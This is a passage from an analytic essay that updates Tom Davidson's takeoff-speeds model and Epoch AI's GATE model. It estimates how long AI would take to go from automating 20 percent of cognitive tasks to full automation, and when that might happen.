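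The work tests offer some evidence for this, since GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval but failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. Davidson similarly says that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest.

Alternatively, cognitive tasks in general may be easier for AI than Davidson thought, in which case the requirement should fall too. He already expected a lower requirement to come with a smaller gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess of two to three orders of magnitude for the gap if full automation needs 1e30 2020-FLOP, and five to six if it needs 1e38 or more. Interpolating between these guesses pairs a 20 percent point at 6e28 with a requirement of about 5e31 and a gap of just under three orders of magnitude. Full automation would then come around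 mid-2028, even earlier than with a fixed gap.

This interpolation probably goes too far, because Davidson initially considered 1e36 much more likely than 1e30, and one surprise about the start shouldn't erase that difference. But it shows that an early placement could reasonably move the end date by anywhere from zero to more than three years.

The figure of 1e36 may also be too high because AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, where generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought extra thinking time could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. At recent growth rates, that would bring full automation forward by ten months to two and a half years.

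### How AI research could shorten the interval

The calculations so far assume constant growth, but AI that can do part of AI research should speed growth up. Davidson's simple calculation, which left out AI's help, gave eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude. His full model, which includes more bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and the economy reduced it to five. The median over thousands of simulations was three years, partly because their median gap was only 3.3 orders of magnitude.

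AI's contribution therefore shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5. Simple arithmetic gives the same number. If AI does a share *f* of research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the rest, and progress speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f).

The speedup is 1.25 times when AI does 20 percent of the tasks, 2 times at 50 percent and 4 times at 75 percent. If AI's share of the tasks rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent as AI crosses the gap, each step takes on average 40 percent as long as it would have without AI, so crossing the gap is 2.5 times faster. The gain could be larger, because firms can run many more AIs than the number of people the AIs replace. Davidson's upper estimate is the cube of this speedup, which is about 1.95 times when AI does 20 percent of the tasks.

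He also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy. By the time AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it might do 40 percent of those in AI research, which would speed research up by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the median date for 20 percent automation is 1.6 years earlier for research than for the economy, but the median dates for 100 percent are less than half a year apart. The median time from 20 to 100 percent is therefore longer for research, at 4.3 years, than for the economy, at 2.9 years.

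Applying the full factor of 2.5 to recent growth would overstate the speedup, because AI can't speed up the construction of chip factories and data centres as easily as programming. If only algorithmic progress accelerates, by the formula above, and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 1.9 years to close instead of 3.3. A start at the end of 2025 then leads to full automation in late 2027.

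Even this could be too fast. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a lack of computing power can slow progress on algorithms no matter how many AIs work on them. Recent growth rates may also already reflect some help from AI, which the calculation would count twice. But Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so any strong feedback probably began after 2025.

With feedback, an early start brings full automation somewhat sooner even if the requirement is fixed at 1e36, because useful AI has longer to help. On the same assumptions, full automation comes in mid-2029 if the start is at the end of 2025, and in autumn 2030 if it is at the end of 2028. In Davidson's model too, a wider gap for a given requirement makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner.

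### Davidson's probabilities after a year

In 2023, Davidson gave rough probabilities for the interval between 20 percent and full automation, assuming that full automation arrives by 2100. He called them "still massively in flux". If AI reached 20 percent at the end of 2025, about a year had passed by December 2026 without full automation, which rules out intervals shorter than about a year. The last column removes the 25 percent he gave to those intervals and rescales the other 75 percent. For example, the chance of an interval under three years becomes (50 − 25) ÷ 75, or 33 percent.

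| Interval from 20 to 100 percent | Davidson's probability in 2023 | After one year without full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 0% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 33% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 73% |
| Under 20 years | 90% | 87% |

An interval under three years puts full automation before the end of 2028, and one under ten years puts it before the end of 2035. The median interval moves from three years to between five and six, which puts full automation around 2031. Davidson's probabilities therefore imply only a one-in-three chance of full automation by the end of 2028, even if it is certain that AI had reached 20 percent by the end of 2025.

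The probabilities change if an early start is a sign that AI is easier to develop in general. Davidson ran a second set of simulations with a median requirement of about 1e31. The median interval fell to 1.7 years, and 80 percent of intervals were shorter than 3.9 years. After one year without full automation, the median would be about 2.7 years, which points to the second half of 2028. But these simulations leave out delays in deploying AI, and Davidson had lengthened his own estimates by about 30 percent to account for those delays.

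The year without full automation is also weak evidence that AI had not reached 20 percent by the end of 2025. Someone evenly split on that question would have given full automation within a year a 25 percent chance if AI had reached 20 percent, and almost none if it hadn't. After a year without full automation, their probability that AI had reached 20 percent would fall from 50 to 43 percent.

### Objections to short intervals

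In 2023, critics raised several objections to Davidson's dates. Most of the objections were that, although AI can speed up its own development, the process will run into obstacles.

Effective compute leaves out training data. AI-written text could degrade what developers collect from the web, and lawsuits and publishers could restrict access to the rest. Davidson accepts that this omission matters but thinks it could speed up or slow down takeoff, depending on how quickly developers can get better data. These data problems existed throughout the recent period of fast growth and didn't stop it. They may matter more for the tasks automated later, since few experts write down how they make difficult judgments.

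Davidson assumes that full automation would have been possible with 2020 algorithms and enough computation. Critics replied that systems built with those algorithms, however large, rely on correlations in their training data and can't reason reliably about unfamiliar situations. If so, the gap has no finite size and the division doesn't work.

The 2025 programming results weaken the strong version of this objection, because models completed unfamiliar tasks that take a skilled person several hours. A weaker version still fits the evidence, because the same models were reliable only on much shorter tasks and so were not reliable enough for work where mistakes are dangerous.

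**A firm may profit from replacing a person with an AI that does worse work.** Suppose a trader earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, while a program brings in $140,000 at almost no cost. The bank makes more money with the program, even though its results are worse. AI could therefore reach 20 percent through work where lower quality is acceptable, then take much longer to automate surgery, engineering or air traffic control. This is another reason to expect a wider gap between 20 percent and full automation if AI reached 20 percent early.

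Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because teams duplicate each other's work. Davidson's model raises research effort to the power of 0.7 by default, so doubling effort speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. Some studies of research suggest a power of about 0.2, which would give a factor of only 1.15. Using a larger duplication penalty in the interactive model moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. Duplication matters for the feedback from AI research, which consists largely of adding researchers, but it affects the constant-growth calculation less because recent growth rates already reflect it.

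**Less economic growth.** In Davidson's model, automation raises GDP, and a larger GDP pays for larger training runs. GDP would rise less if displaced workers moved to less productive jobs. Slower growth probably matters little over three or four years, since investors have so far funded AI long before it visibly affected national output.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Critics estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by about 20 months. If a gap of four orders of magnitude would otherwise take 3.3 years to close, this delay would move full automation from spring 2029 to the end of 2030.

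Davidson also adjusted in the other direction, raising the probability of an interval under one year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that no smooth model can represent.

### The model's default path

The default path of Davidson's model reaches 1 percent automation only around 2029. That date was very likely at least three or four years too late. Workers' reports of saved time imply that AI was already doing several percent of US cognitive work in late 2025, though probably less worldwide, and the share of work AI can do must be at least as large as the share it does.

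The simulations with random assumptions allow for faster progress. The *Monte Carlo analysis* has median dates of 2038 for 20 percent automation and 2043 for 100 percent. Only 1 percent of simulations reached 20 percent automation before late 2024, and 10 percent before late 2027. Interpolating between these dates gives about a 5 percent chance that AI had reached 20 percent by the end of 2025. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly later median of 2045 for full automation, and an interval of 3.6 years between 20 and 100 percent.

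Investors also moved earlier than the model predicted. In its simulations, the median date for investors to "wake up" to AI's potential and sharply increase spending is 2036. Yet AI chips were already multiplying faster in 2025 than Davidson expected the world's total computing power to grow after the wake-up. The comparison is inexact because Davidson's figure includes all chips, and manufacturers can make more AI chips by making fewer of other kinds.

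Shifting the median path four years earlier would put full automation in 2039. Keeping the requirement at 1e36 and using recent growth rates puts it at the end of 2031. Faster growth in effective compute therefore explains most of the difference between the model's dates and a date in the early 2030s, and it would matter even if AI had been far below 20 percent automation in 2025.

### Partial automation in GATE

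*GATE* starts from a higher number than Davidson's model. It assumes that 10 percent of tasks were automated at the start of 2025, with a plausible range of 5 to 20 percent. Epoch AI didn't get this figure by testing AI, so it doesn't show that AI was halfway to Davidson's threshold.

One source is the share of world output spent on computing, which had reached about 0.1 percent by the 2000s. In GATE's equations, that share corresponds to 10 percent automation. The other is a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that the task content of production changed by a net amount of about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017. Most of the 10 percent therefore comes from older technology that Davidson's scale leaves out.

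Above a certain amount of effective compute, GATE adds the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude past the starting point ÷ size of the gap).

Under GATE's default settings, full automation needs 10^36.5 effective FLOP and the gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude, so the share stays at 10 percent until the largest training run is about 70,000 times larger than at the start of 2025. To match Davidson's 20 percent, AI would have to automate a fifth of the remaining tasks, which would bring the share to 28 percent on GATE's scale.

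If growth stayed at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the share would start to rise in early 2029 and reach 28 percent around the start of 2030 and 100 percent around the start of 2034. GATE's own simulations don't follow this steady path because they let investment respond to the economy. GATE also allows longer thinking to substitute for training, which could make each date up to about two years earlier.

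The long flat stretch is hard to reconcile with 2025, when language models were already saving people time on tasks that older software couldn't do. The end date may also be too late because of a mismatch in units. Epoch AI took the requirement from Cotra's work, which assumes the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures effective compute with the algorithms of 2025. At 0.4 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year, the five-year gap makes the target 100 times higher. Correcting for this would move full automation to spring 2032, close to the date from Davidson's fixed requirement.

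The Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate parts of his job expected slower progress than the earliest of these calculated dates, spring 2029, implies. He gave AI an even chance of writing one of his articles by a date within months of that, so reaching 100 percent in spring 2029 would require AI to master nearly all other cognitive tasks at about the same time.
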